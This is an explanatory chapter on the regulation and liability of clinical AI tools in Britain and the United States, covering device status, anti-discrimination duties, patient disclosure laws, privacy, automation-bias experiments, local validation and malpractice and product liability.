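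Countries can differ on whether an ambient scribe is a medical device. In the United States, a scribe that only drafts a note is probably not a device. In April 2025 NHS England, which then ran the health service in England, advised that scribes using generative AI to summarise consultations probably are devices and need at least class I status. With that status, a hospital knows who is legally responsible for the product, but a self-certified class I scribe has had no independent review.

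Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have also had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. Clinicians and patients can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

The MHRA runs a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock to find out where these rules do not fit AI. Companies and regulators examine a product's problems together under controlled conditions. The MHRA chose five technologies for the pilot, including software from Philips that drafts the conclusion of a radiology report and a system from Newton's Tree that monitors AI tools after hospitals install them. A second phase added seven more. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale. The programme can show the MHRA which kinds of evidence are practical, but it may not reveal the problems of less careful companies, because it includes only a few willing ones.

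In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by Professor Alastair Denniston, an ophthalmologist. Its recommendations were due in 2026, and the MHRA intends to use them in a new regulatory framework. The commission sought evidence on whether the current rules are adequate, how to keep patients safe as AI products change, and how to divide responsibility between regulators, companies, health care organisations and individual clinicians. The commission can only advise, so if a recommendation needs new legal duties, the government would have to change the 2002 regulations before it could bind a manufacturer or a hospital.

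## Duties of hospitals and clinicians who use a device

An American hospital's duties are spread across device law, civil rights law, privacy law, state statutes and professional standards. US law has no counterpart to Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which lists a hospital's duties in one place. Ethics courses cover many of the same topics under headings such as fairness, autonomy and confidentiality, but only some of what they teach is a legal duty.

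### Use outside the cleared purpose

Using a device for a purpose or patient outside its labelling is called off-label use. Federal law leaves that choice to the practitioner. A practical reason is that companies often test on adults first, so doctors who treat children would otherwise have to do without many products.

The permission covers the doctor's decision, but the evidence behind the device does not stretch to fit it. If a radiologist runs the brain-bleed tool on a child, several things fall away:

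- The published sensitivity and specificity no longer apply. A young child's skull and brain look different on CT, and the tool could do better or worse than it does on adults.
- The labelling warns of situations in which the tool may fail, but the manufacturer compiled those warnings from adult scans.
- The manufacturer tests each update on adults. A new version could improve for them and get worse for children without anyone noticing.
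- The vendor's contract may exclude any promise about performance outside the labelled use.

**Example – A child's scan in the queue**

A hospital sends every head CT to the brain-bleed tool, and nobody has set an age filter. The tool does not flag a nine-year-old's scan, so three flagged adult scans move ahead of it.

No doctor chose to use the tool on this child. Federal law protects a practitioner's decision about a patient, and an unnoticed software setting is hard to describe as such a decision. An age filter would end the off-label use, but the child would still wait behind the flagged adults because the tool can't flag a scan it never receives. The hospital also needs a rule for children's scans, for example that a radiologist reads them first.

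A hospital that wants to use the tool on children can first run it on stored children's scans and compare the output with the final reports. If the aim is to produce generalizable knowledge rather than to check the hospital's own service, the project may count as research. Research normally needs ethics board review and may fall under the FDA's rules on investigational devices.

### How unrepresentative data produces unequal errors

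Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error over the training examples. A group with few examples contributes little to that total, so the model can do badly on the group and still have a low total error. The model also has fewer examples from which to learn what disease looks like in those patients. If the test scans have the same mix of patients as the training scans, the test will not reveal the problem.

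Suppose a company tests the brain-bleed tool on 1,000 bleeds, 900 from a well-represented group and 100 from a poorly represented one. The tool finds 828 bleeds (92%) in the first group and 72 (72%) in the second. The company publishes the overall sensitivity of 90%, but the tool misses bleeds three and a half times as often in the second group.

Daneshjou and colleagues measured a gap of this kind in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022). They assembled 656 images of skin lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and made sure dark skin was well represented. One algorithm, DeepDerm, detected 69% of the cancers on the lightest skin and 23% on the darkest. Training the algorithms further on the diverse images closed the gap between light and dark skin. That is good evidence that the original training data caused much of the gap, although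 the image set was small and came from one medical centre.

### The federal rule on discriminatory tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. 45 CFR 92.210, reproduced in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), applies that ban to clinical software. The regulation binds "covered entities", which include nearly all hospitals and most doctors' practices because they take Medicare or Medicaid payments. A manufacturer that only sells software is not normally a covered entity.

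The rule covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. A sepsis score is included whether or not the FDA counts it as a device, and so is a formula on a laminated card. There are three parts:

1. A covered entity must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such tools.
2. It must make reasonable efforts, on a continuing basis, to identify uses of tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics.
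3. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The first part took effect in July 2024 and the other two on 1 May 2025.

A sepsis score that uses the patient's age falls under all three parts. The brain-bleed tool may fall only under the first, because its input is an image with no variable for race or sex. However, a model that never receives a patient's race can still make more errors in one racial group. The skin-lesion algorithms, for example, worked from images alone. A hospital that checked only for named variables would meet the second duty but miss such errors.

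The regulation does not define "reasonable efforts", but when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published it in 2024, HHS listed factors it might consider: the organisation's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. HHS would therefore expect more of a large hospital than of a two-doctor practice. Using a tool off-label would also make it harder for a hospital to show that it had made reasonable efforts.

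For the sepsis score, a hospital might ask the vendor for a list of inputs, compare missed cases and false alarms by age and sex in its own records, and document the results. If the score missed more cases in older women, the hospital could lower the alert threshold for them, add a manual check or stop using the score. The rule does not ban the use of variables such as age and sex. Age predicts many illnesses, and removing it could make a score less accurate for everyone.

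The AMA supports the ban but fought the duties attached to it. Its *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* describes the rule as creating new liability for physicians, which the association strongly opposed. The objection has some force for a family doctor who cannot see how a score works, but less for a hospital that chose the product and holds the records needed to check it.

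Two events in the following two years raised doubts about the rule's future. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down gender identity provisions of the same 2024 regulation. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists those provisions, which do not include section 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the regulation is still in force.

The second event, which could matter more, came in July 2026, when HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the older statute on race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, regardless of intent. HHS will now pursue only intentional discrimination under Title VI, though it will still consider statistical disparities as possible evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*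 (2026) notes that the change, which HHS issued without notice and comment, applies only to Title VI.

Section 92.210 still stands, but its reach is less certain for race. Section 1557 takes its prohibited grounds and enforcement mechanisms from older statutes, including Title VI, so a hospital could argue that a tool that works worse for Black patients now breaks the rule only if someone intended that result. The argument fits poorly with the second and third duties, because a hospital would not need to make continuing efforts to discover discrimination it intended. The same doubt does not arise for age, sex or disability, which Title VI does not cover. Federal action over an unintended racial gap now looks unlikely, but a hospital that finds one and ignores it creates evidence that could later count against it.

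### When a patient must be told

No general federal law requires doctors to tell patients that AI was used. State informed consent law requires doctors to explain the important risks of a proposed treatment and the alternatives to it. Some states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others what a reasonable doctor would disclose. Neither test clearly covers software that helped a radiologist decide which scan to open first, and courts have had few cases on the question.

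Several states have passed laws specific to AI. Horowitz (2026) reports in *States are writing their own playbook* that states are setting different rules on chatbot disclosures, ambient scribes and mental health while federal policy stays unsettled. The table compares three state laws. AMA (2024) describes California's law and the original version of Utah's, which Utah narrowed in 2025.

| | California, AB 3030 | Texas, SB 1188 | Utah, SB 149 as amended |
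|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2025 | September 2025 | May 2024, narrowed in May 2025 |
| Trigger | Generative AI produces a message to a patient about clinical information | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on the patient's record | A patient deals with generative AI in a high-risk exchange, such as one that collects health details and gives medical advice |
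| Effect of a clinician's review | Removes the duty to disclose | None: the practitioner must review the AI's records and also disclose | Not a stated exemption |
| What the patient must learn | That AI generated the message, and how to reach a human | That the practitioner used AI | That the patient is dealing with AI |

State laws on telling patients about AI use differ most over whether human review removes the duty to disclose. A doctor in California who reads and approves an AI-drafted reply to a patient does not have to disclose that AI wrote it. In Texas, a doctor who relies on AI to suggest a diagnosis must tell the patient, even after checking the suggestion carefully.

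The California and Utah laws do not cover the brain-bleed tool, because it generates no message and the patient never interacts with it. In Texas, a hospital could argue that the tool is used for triage and not for diagnosis, as its clearance states. But a second Texas law, in force since January 2026, refers more broadly to AI used in relation to a health care service. It requires the provider to tell the patient about the AI by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. A Texas hospital would be safer putting a notice in its admission papers than relying on the distinction between triage and diagnosis.

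The ethical argument for routine disclosure begins with respect for the patient, who may care how a decision was made even when knowing would change nothing. Disclosure can also help catch errors, because a patient who knows that software drafted the visit summary has a reason to read it closely and may spot a wrong dose. A patient who learns about the AI only after something goes wrong may reasonably feel deceived.

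However, hospitals do not tell patients about the other software that shapes a scan or laboratory result, and patients are less likely to read a longer consent form. A notice can also do harm if it shifts responsibility to a patient who has no real power to refuse, such as the man with the missed bleed, who could not have asked for a different queue. AMA (2024) suggests that tools whose output a physician independently validates, such as ambient scribes, may need less disclosure than tools that act without review.

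*Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) proposes deciding case by case whether to tell patients about an AI tool, based on how likely the tool is to cause harm and whether the patient could act on the information. This test works better than a rule of always or never disclosing. It would require disclosure of a chatbot that answers patients directly, because a patient can ask for a human, but would usually not require a separate conversation about AI that triages scans. Its main weakness is that the hospital applies it to itself. It also assumes that a clinician's review makes harm unlikely, which the experiments described below put in doubt.

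### Patient data, vendors and chatbots

The main federal privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which binds health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital may send scans to an outside AI vendor for treatment or hospital operations without asking each patient for permission. But it must first sign a business associate agreement, a contract that limits what the vendor may do with the data and makes the vendor directly answerable for protecting it.

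The contract's clause on data reuse deserves the most careful reading. A vendor may want to strip identifying details from the scans and train new products on them. If the contract allows this, HIPAA generally stops applying once the vendor has properly removed the details. Head scans are a special problem because software can reconstruct a face from them. In a 2019 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Schwarz and colleagues reported using face-recognition software to match photographs of volunteers with faces reconstructed from their research MRI scans. The software picked the right scan for 70 of 84 people (83%).

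If the hospital has no such agreement with the company that runs a general chatbot, a doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a personal account has disclosed them to an outsider without permission. The hospital must then assess whether it has a reportable breach and, if so, tell the patient within 60 days. This applies even if the chatbot gave a useful answer or the doctor deleted the conversation.

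HIPAA's simpler method of removing identifiers requires taking out the patient's name and 17 other kinds of detail, including full dates, such as the day of admission, and most places smaller than a state. "A 43-year-old admitted in Fresno on 3 May" still contains two of these, the city and the date. A doctor can avoid the problem by asking a general question about the condition or by using a version of the product the hospital has under contract.

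Some risks remain even with a vendor agreement. The AMA's report warns that generative models have revealed sensitive training data in response to certain prompts, and advises collecting only the data a tool needs.

Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that a rule finalised in November will give providers 15 days to grant patients access to their records and require them to transfer the records electronically to a personal health app free of charge. HIPAA usually stops protecting the records once they reach an app that the patient chose and that does not work for the provider. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads its users, but the AMA describes the agency as under-resourced and its privacy powers as limited. A clinician whose patient plans to upload a full record to a chatbot can at least explain these gaps in protection.

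### Does human review catch the errors?

US rules on decision support and triage tools and California's disclosure law rely on clinicians to notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested whether clinicians do notice by knowingly giving them incorrect AI advice.

Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a grade for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

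| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment was small and artificial. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were false, and no patient depended on the answers. A grade is also partly a matter of opinion, so a suggestion may sway a reader more easily than on a factual question such as whether a scan shows blood.

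In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians catch an AI model's errors. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each judged the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays: two without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. The biased model might, for example, overdiagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the model's answer alone or with an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced it.

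| | Change from unaided accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | Up 2.9 percentage points |
| Accurate model, with explanation | Up 4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | Down 11.3 points |
| Biased model, with explanation | Down 9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the pictures highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians but mostly did not. The independent-review condition for decision support software relies on showing the basis of a recommendation, which did little to protect the patient in this experiment.

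*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a more recent trial, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT, a large language model. The doctors were randomly assigned to receive either sound advice throughout or advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 85% in the group given sound advice and 73% in the group given some flawed advice. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, and they were free to ignore the advice.

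Results from ordinary practice are less alarming. In the study of 9,954 head scans described earlier, radiologists' sensitivity for brain bleeds was about the same with and without Aidoc's tool. A triage tool gives radiologists less to rely on than a suggested diagnosis does, because they still read the whole scan.

Human review therefore catches some of a device's errors but misses others, and how many it misses depends on the task. A regulator or hospital that relies on human review should find out how often clinicians using the product catch its mistakes, which can be measured by planting a few errors in a test. Hospitals can also have clinicians form an opinion before they see the software's output. A radiologist who records a grade before opening the AI's suggestion can still change the grade, but has something to compare the suggestion with. This takes longer, and it is impossible where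 the software is meant to assess cases before a clinician does, as in triage.

### Local checks before and after installation

Professional bodies agree that a hospital should check whether a device works on its own patients. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The two organizations ask hospitals to set up a governance structure for AI, protect data, assess risk and bias, monitor quality after installation, report safety events confidentially, and train staff. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose accreditation for ignoring it.

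The American College of Radiology recognises imaging departments through its ARCH-AI programme. Participating departments keep an inventory of their AI products, review products before buying them, document how staff should use them and monitor their performance, partly through a national registry where they can compare their results with others'. The American Medical Association has a policy of working with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for validating decision support and explaining it to doctors.

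Hospitals usually check the brain-bleed tool locally with a silent trial, in which the software runs for some weeks without influencing care and the hospital compares its flags with the radiologists' final reports. Suppose the emergency department described earlier, where one scan in ten shows a bleed, tests the tool on 500 scans this way.

| | Expected in the trial | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
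| Bleeds | 45 of 50 flagged | Sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96% |
| Scans with no bleed | 23 of 450 flagged | Specificity of about 95%; a drop to 74%, as at the Danish hospital, would give 117 false flags |

A few weeks of counting would be enough to expose a problem like the Danish one, but not to distinguish a tool that finds 90% of bleeds from one that finds 82%. It would also show very little about how a tool performs in small groups of patients. Hospitals therefore have reason to keep counting after installation and to pool their results.

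Many hospitals that use predictive models have not tested them for accuracy or bias on their own data. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had done so for bias. A federal analysis of the following year's survey found higher rates, about four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias, but it included hospitals that had checked only some of their models. Both surveys rely on self-reports and mainly cover predictions built into patient record systems, such as readmission risk, so they may not reflect how radiology departments test imaging software.

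Hospitals are about to lose some of the information they use for these checks. Since January 2025, federally certified record software that offered a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about the tool, including who funded it, which patients it was meant for, what data it learned from and how well it performed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). People often call this list a model card. In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification programme, abolished the requirement in a rule called HTI-5. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

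ONC made the change to reduce costs and increase competition. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the whole rule is expected to save $1.5 billion, and ONC argues that lighter requirements will bring more developers into the market and give providers more choice. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, counters that the burden of investigating each tool now falls on hospitals. Yesil reports that Epic, a large record-system vendor, has promised to keep providing the documentation, but smaller developers are not obliged to.

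A hospital could learn from the model card whether a score used race or age, which is the first thing it must find out under 92.210. The card did not test the software, and busy clinicians may seldom have opened it. Vendors no longer have to disclose whether a score uses race or age, but hospitals must still find out. A hospital can still require the card's 31 items in its purchase contracts, and a large one probably has the bargaining power to insist.

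Small hospitals find it harder to run a silent trial because they have fewer staff and fewer patients. Olsen (2026) reported in June, in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, that when HHS asked the health sector what it wanted from federal AI policy, the replies included requests for help with governance and with evaluating tools. Until that help arrives, a small hospital's most realistic option is to use results from a larger hospital with similar patients and scanners, and then keep its own count of misses and false alarms.

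## Who is liable when a patient is harmed

When a device contributes to an injury, the patient or family may sue the clinician, the hospital, the manufacturer or all three. In the United States, state law governs most of these claims, and courts mostly apply rules they developed before clinical AI existed.

### The elements of negligence

A patient who sues for negligence must prove four elements, each on the standard of "more likely than not":

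- Duty: the defendant owed the patient reasonable care. A radiologist who reads a patient's scan has this duty even if the two never meet.
- Breach: the defendant fell below the standard of care. Other radiologists usually testify about what a competent colleague would have done.
- Causation: the breach led to the injury.
- Damage: the patient suffered a real injury. A mistake that someone corrects in time is not enough.

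Causation is often the hardest element to prove in a claim about delay. Suppose a patient with a large brain bleed had a 40% chance of survival with prompt treatment, and a negligent delay cut that chance to 20%. If the patient dies, the family recovers nothing under the traditional rule, because the patient would probably have died anyway. Some states compensate for the lost chance itself, so a family with losses of $1 million might receive $200,000.

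### Four cases with the brain-bleed tool

When a scan shows a bleed, the tool is right only if it flags the scan. A radiologist follows the tool by opening flagged scans first and leaving unflagged ones in their place in the queue.

| | Does harm follow? | What the standard of care asks | Likely defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right, radiologist follows it | Not from delay | A competent reading of the scan | Probably none |
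| Tool right, radiologist ignores the flag | Possibly, if the wait makes the bleed worse | Would a competent radiologist have opened the scan sooner? | Radiologist and hospital |
| Tool wrong, radiologist leaves the scan in the queue | Possibly, for the same reason | Did anything else show that the scan was urgent? | Radiologist, hospital and manufacturer |
| Tool wrong, radiologist opens the scan early anyway | Not from delay | A competent reading of the scan | Probably none |

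The software logs the time of each alert, so there is a record when a radiologist ignores a correct flag. Arguing that most flags are false, as they are in the outpatient clinic described earlier, would be a weak defence, because a flagged scan there is still far more likely than the average scan to show a bleed, and opening it takes little time.

The man with the missed bleed illustrates the third case. A radiologist who worked through the list in the usual order probably met the standard of care. That could change if the request form mentioned a head injury and blood thinners, because a competent radiologist might have moved that scan up without help from software. A radiologist who opens the scan and overlooks the bleed cannot use the missing flag as a defense, because every scan needs a normal reading whether or not the software flags it.

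False flags can also harm patients whose own scans the tool handled correctly, if they have to wait while falsely flagged scans are read first. Or a radiologist may trust a false flag and report a bleed that isn't there, and the patient's doctor may then stop a blood thinner that was preventing a stroke.

### Advice that departs from usual practice

Liability is harder to predict when software recommends a treatment that most doctors would not choose than when it only changes the order of work, as a triage tool does. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked through eight scenarios that vary in whether the software recommends standard care, whether the recommendation is correct, and whether the doctor follows it. They concluded that a doctor would face liability only for departing from the standard of care and injuring the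 patient as a result.

Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 10 mg and the software recommends 15 mg for one patient. A doctor who gives 15 mg and harms the patient is probably liable, even though the software recommended that dose. A doctor who gives 10 mg is probably not liable, even if the software was right and the patient is harmed by the lower dose.

The law rewards doctors for using AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes three lawyers who describe AI as safest when used "as a confirmatory tool". The lawyers saw this as a problem, because software that outperforms doctors will sometimes disagree with them, and doctors who fear a lawsuit may reject the better advice. They also suggested that doctors ask their malpractice insurers how their policies cover AI.

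Later writers have mostly accepted this reading of the law, but some doubt that cases will turn out as it predicts. Mock jurors, whose views the next section describes, have been more forgiving of doctors who follow unusual AI advice. State medical boards, which can discipline a doctor even if no patient sues, may be less forgiving. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards suggested that its members hold clinicians, rather than software makers, responsible for errors made with AI, according to Healthcare Brew (2025).

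### How the standard of care could come to require AI

The standard of care depends largely on what competent doctors do, so it can change as practice changes. If specialty societies recommended AI tools that detect brain bleeds and most emergency departments used one, an expert could testify that a competent department would have had one. A doctor could then face a claim for not using AI. The AMA already treats liability for "non-use" as one of the questions state legislators need to settle.

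This is unlikely to happen soon for most devices. Many courts protect a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority of the profession, even if most doctors now practice differently. A patient would also have to prove that using the tool would have changed the outcome. That would be difficult for brain bleeds, because in the study described earlier, Aidoc's tool barely changed how long radiologists took to report scans.

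Courts can occasionally find clinicians negligent even when they followed customary practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State found ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a simple glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although the profession did not routinely test people that young. Few courts have followed that decision. But in 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers whose summaries of the law many courts consult, approved a restatement of malpractice law that gives custom somewhat less weight. A patient could plausibly argue that a clinician was negligent for not using a cheap, accurate and widely available AI tool, even if most clinicians did not use it.

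Even if the standard of care came to require doctors to use AI, it would not require them to follow its advice. A doctor who gave ten times the normal dose because software proposed it would still be negligent. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau warned in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that if the law made it risky to disagree with a machine, doctors might gradually lose the skills they need to notice when it is wrong.

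### When the hospital is liable

Under vicarious liability, a hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself. For example, if a radiologist employed by the hospital negligently ignores an AI device's flag, the patient can sue both the radiologist and the hospital.

Many radiologists work for a separate company that contracts with the hospital, and vicarious liability does not normally extend to contractors. Many states make an exception if the hospital presented the radiologist as its own. A patient who arrives by ambulance does not choose a radiology company and has little reason to suspect that one exists.

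A hospital can also be negligent in its own right, for example by choosing a tool without checking the evidence, skipping an update that corrects a known fault, or failing to tell radiologists that the tool stopped working overnight. Law360 reports that Glenn Cohen, a lawyer who co-wrote the 2019 analysis, thinks hospitals should bear some liability if they buy and implement AI poorly.

It is unclear how much testing a court would expect a hospital to do. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a New Mexico court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for the design of a defective jaw implant that a surgeon had chosen, but it left open whether the hospital should have investigated the product. The judges worried that hospitals might spend heavily on repeating the FDA's work with much less data.

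That worry is weaker for AI. A hospital cannot usefully repeat a laboratory test on an implant, but only the hospital can test the brain-bleed tool on its own patients' scans. The FDA has not tested the tool on those scans. Courts also compare a hospital with other hospitals, and most of those that use predictive models already report testing them on their own data. As more of them do so, a hospital that did no testing will find that harder to defend.

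**Example – A tool nobody tested**

A hospital installs the brain-bleed tool without a silent trial. The tool's specificity is 74% on the hospital's older patients, compared with the published 95%, so falsely flagged scans fill the top of the list. Radiologists complain for three months, but nobody investigates. The tool then misses a patient's bleed, so the scan waits two hours behind 15 falsely flagged ones, and the patient suffers brain damage.

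The radiologist who read the scans in order may have met the standard of care. The hospital has a much weaker defense, because it could have found the problem by counting for a few weeks and its own staff had reported it.

### When the manufacturer is liable

A patient can sue a manufacturer for negligence or under product liability law, which recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a corrupted file in one hospital's copy of the software. A design defect affects every copy. The third kind is a failure to give adequate warnings or instructions.

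In many states, a patient who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. For a neural network, this could require expensive experts and access to the company's files. Cohen told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to obtain information about how an AI product works, to propose a better design, and to prove that the AI caused the poor outcome. If competitors' brain-bleed tools on sale at the time handled calcium deposits without difficulty, the patient has some evidence that a better design was feasible.

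Claims over inadequate warnings are more promising for patients, because they can compare what the manufacturer knew with what it disclosed. If the manufacturer's own tests showed poor results on one model of scanner and the manual did not mention this, the patient does not need to explain how the neural network works. But HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* points out that AI output is probabilistic, which makes it hard to decide what a warning should cover. A manual that listed every possible error would protect the company without helping a radiologist.

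Under the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer normally has to warn the doctor, who is expected to pass on what the patient needs to know. The rule suits prescription drugs better than triage tools, because a triage tool's manual may go to the hospital's IT department instead of the doctor. It suits a product such as UpDoc even less, because UpDoc talks to patients directly. The patient must usually also prove that a better warning would have changed what the doctor did, which is difficult if the doctor never read the manual.

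Some claims may fail earlier, because product liability law covers products and courts have often treated software as a service. Many reasoned that clinical software only advises a doctor, who makes the decision. That view is changing. In May 2025, in a case about a teenager's suicide, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed. The claims concerned the app's design, and the court did not treat all of the chatbot's output as a product. A patient could draw the same distinction between a triage tool's design and the information it displays.

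### Why the route to market matters

Even a patient with good evidence of a defect may be unable to sue the manufacturer. Federal law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court treats some injury claims as such requirements, because a verdict against a manufacturer in effect forces it to change its product. In two cases involving Medtronic, a device company, the Court set out when federal law preempts these claims.

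In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a patient's claims over a failed pacemaker to proceed. The pacemaker had reached the market through a 510(k). The Court reasoned that the FDA had assessed the device's equivalence to an older one and had not set safety requirements for its design. It also found the federal rules on manufacturing and labelling too general to displace state law.

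In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in a patient's coronary artery during a procedure. The FDA had reviewed evidence of the catheter's safety and effectiveness and approved it through a PMA. The manufacturer could not change the approved design without permission. The Court held that federal law blocked claims that the design or labelling should have been different. A patient can still sue if the manufacturer broke an FDA requirement and state law imposes the same duty.

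| Route to market | Claim against the manufacturer | Example from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Usually allowed | Scaida |
| PMA | Usually blocked, unless the manufacturer broke an FDA requirement | SimpleScreen CRC |
| De Novo | Unsettled | ContaCT |
| Not a device | Device preemption does not apply | Drug recommendations based on guidelines |

Since about 96% of AI devices were cleared through a 510(k), preemption will seldom protect their manufacturers. This makes sense because the FDA examines a 510(k) device less closely, which leaves more for a court to examine after an injury.

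The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether De Novo authorisation blocks patients' claims under state law. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a federal court in Louisiana accepted a manufacturer's argument that De Novo authorisation of a glucose monitor blocked a patient's claims, but other courts are free to disagree. Medical Economics (2025) notes that the case did not directly involve AI but could have major implications for AI devices. Few AI devices are De Novo, but the special controls that the FDA writes for a De Novo device also apply to later 510(k) devices of the same type. If more courts treat special controls as requirements that displace state law, the maker of a brain-bleed tool could try the same defence.

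Preemption protects only the manufacturer. If it blocks a patient's claim against the manufacturer, the patient can still sue the doctor and the hospital, who may have to defend a design they did not choose.

### What courts have decided so far

There was essentially no case law on medical AI when Price and colleagues wrote in 2019. In 2026, the law firm HLC still found little on duty, causation or how to divide liability when an AI tool injures a patient. Lawyers therefore argue from cases about older software.

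Mello and Guha's 2024 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found 51 cases in which software had contributed to a physical injury while a person was involved in the decision, according to a summary by ACSH, a science advocacy group. Some cases were from outside health care. The medical ones concerned faulty software for managing care, doctors who relied on a program's advice, and faulty software inside devices such as surgical robots.

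| Case | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022) | A hospital's system for ordering care | The court let the patient's side pursue a claim that a defective interface had misled doctors |
| *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023) | A screening tool for heart abnormalities | The developer was not liable for a patient's death |
| *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024) | A continuous glucose monitor | The court held that federal law blocked the claims |

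None of these decisions depended on how a neural network or a language model works. *Lowe* is still useful to patients because it shows that a developer can be liable for a confusing screen even when a doctor entered the order. A lawyer could make a similar argument about a triage tool whose "no bleed suspected" label looked like a diagnosis.

The Supreme Court of Alabama's decision in *Sampson* is more useful to developers. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the company avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Most vendors of clinical software include a similar term. If other courts gave it the same effect, a patient could lose a claim against the developer because of a contract they never saw.

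Cases about newer devices have begun to appear. Reuters reported in February 2026 that two patients in Texas had sued over the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery. Both had strokes after their operations and allege that AI added to the system contributed to their injuries. The companies involved deny this. A complaint gives only the plaintiff's account, and many lawsuits end in private settlements that give later courts no guidance.

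### How contracts move the cost

An indemnity clause is a promise by one party to pay another's losses. It can change who ultimately pays, but it does not normally stop an injured patient from suing either party.

Suppose a jury awards a patient $2 million and finds the hospital 30% responsible and the manufacturer 70%. The hospital would pay $600,000 and the manufacturer $1.4 million, unless their contract divided the damages differently.

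| Contract | Hospital pays | Manufacturer pays |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $600,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Hospital covers all the manufacturer's losses | $2,000,000 | Nothing |
| Manufacturer covers the hospital's losses, up to $250,000 | $350,000 | $1,650,000 |

Under the middle contract, the manufacturer pays nothing for a fault that was mostly its own, so it has less reason to prevent the next one. The hospital's insurance also may not cover the extra $1.4 million, because many policies exclude liability that the policyholder took on by contract.

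Large hospital groups can negotiate these terms, but a small practice may have to accept the vendor's standard form. A doctor who owns a practice should look for the indemnity clause, any cap on the vendor's liability, and any statement that the user is solely responsible for clinical decisions. Cohen also expects such agreements to complicate patients' lawsuits, because the hospital and the vendor may blame each other and then go to court again over who must reimburse whom.

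### The AMA's proposals and the replies

The AMA has long wanted developers to bear more of the liability. In an earlier policy, reported by MedTech Dive, it called for developers of autonomous AI, rather than physicians, to be liable for the AI's errors. In 2025 it asked the federal government to limit physicians' liability for "AI errors and performance issues".

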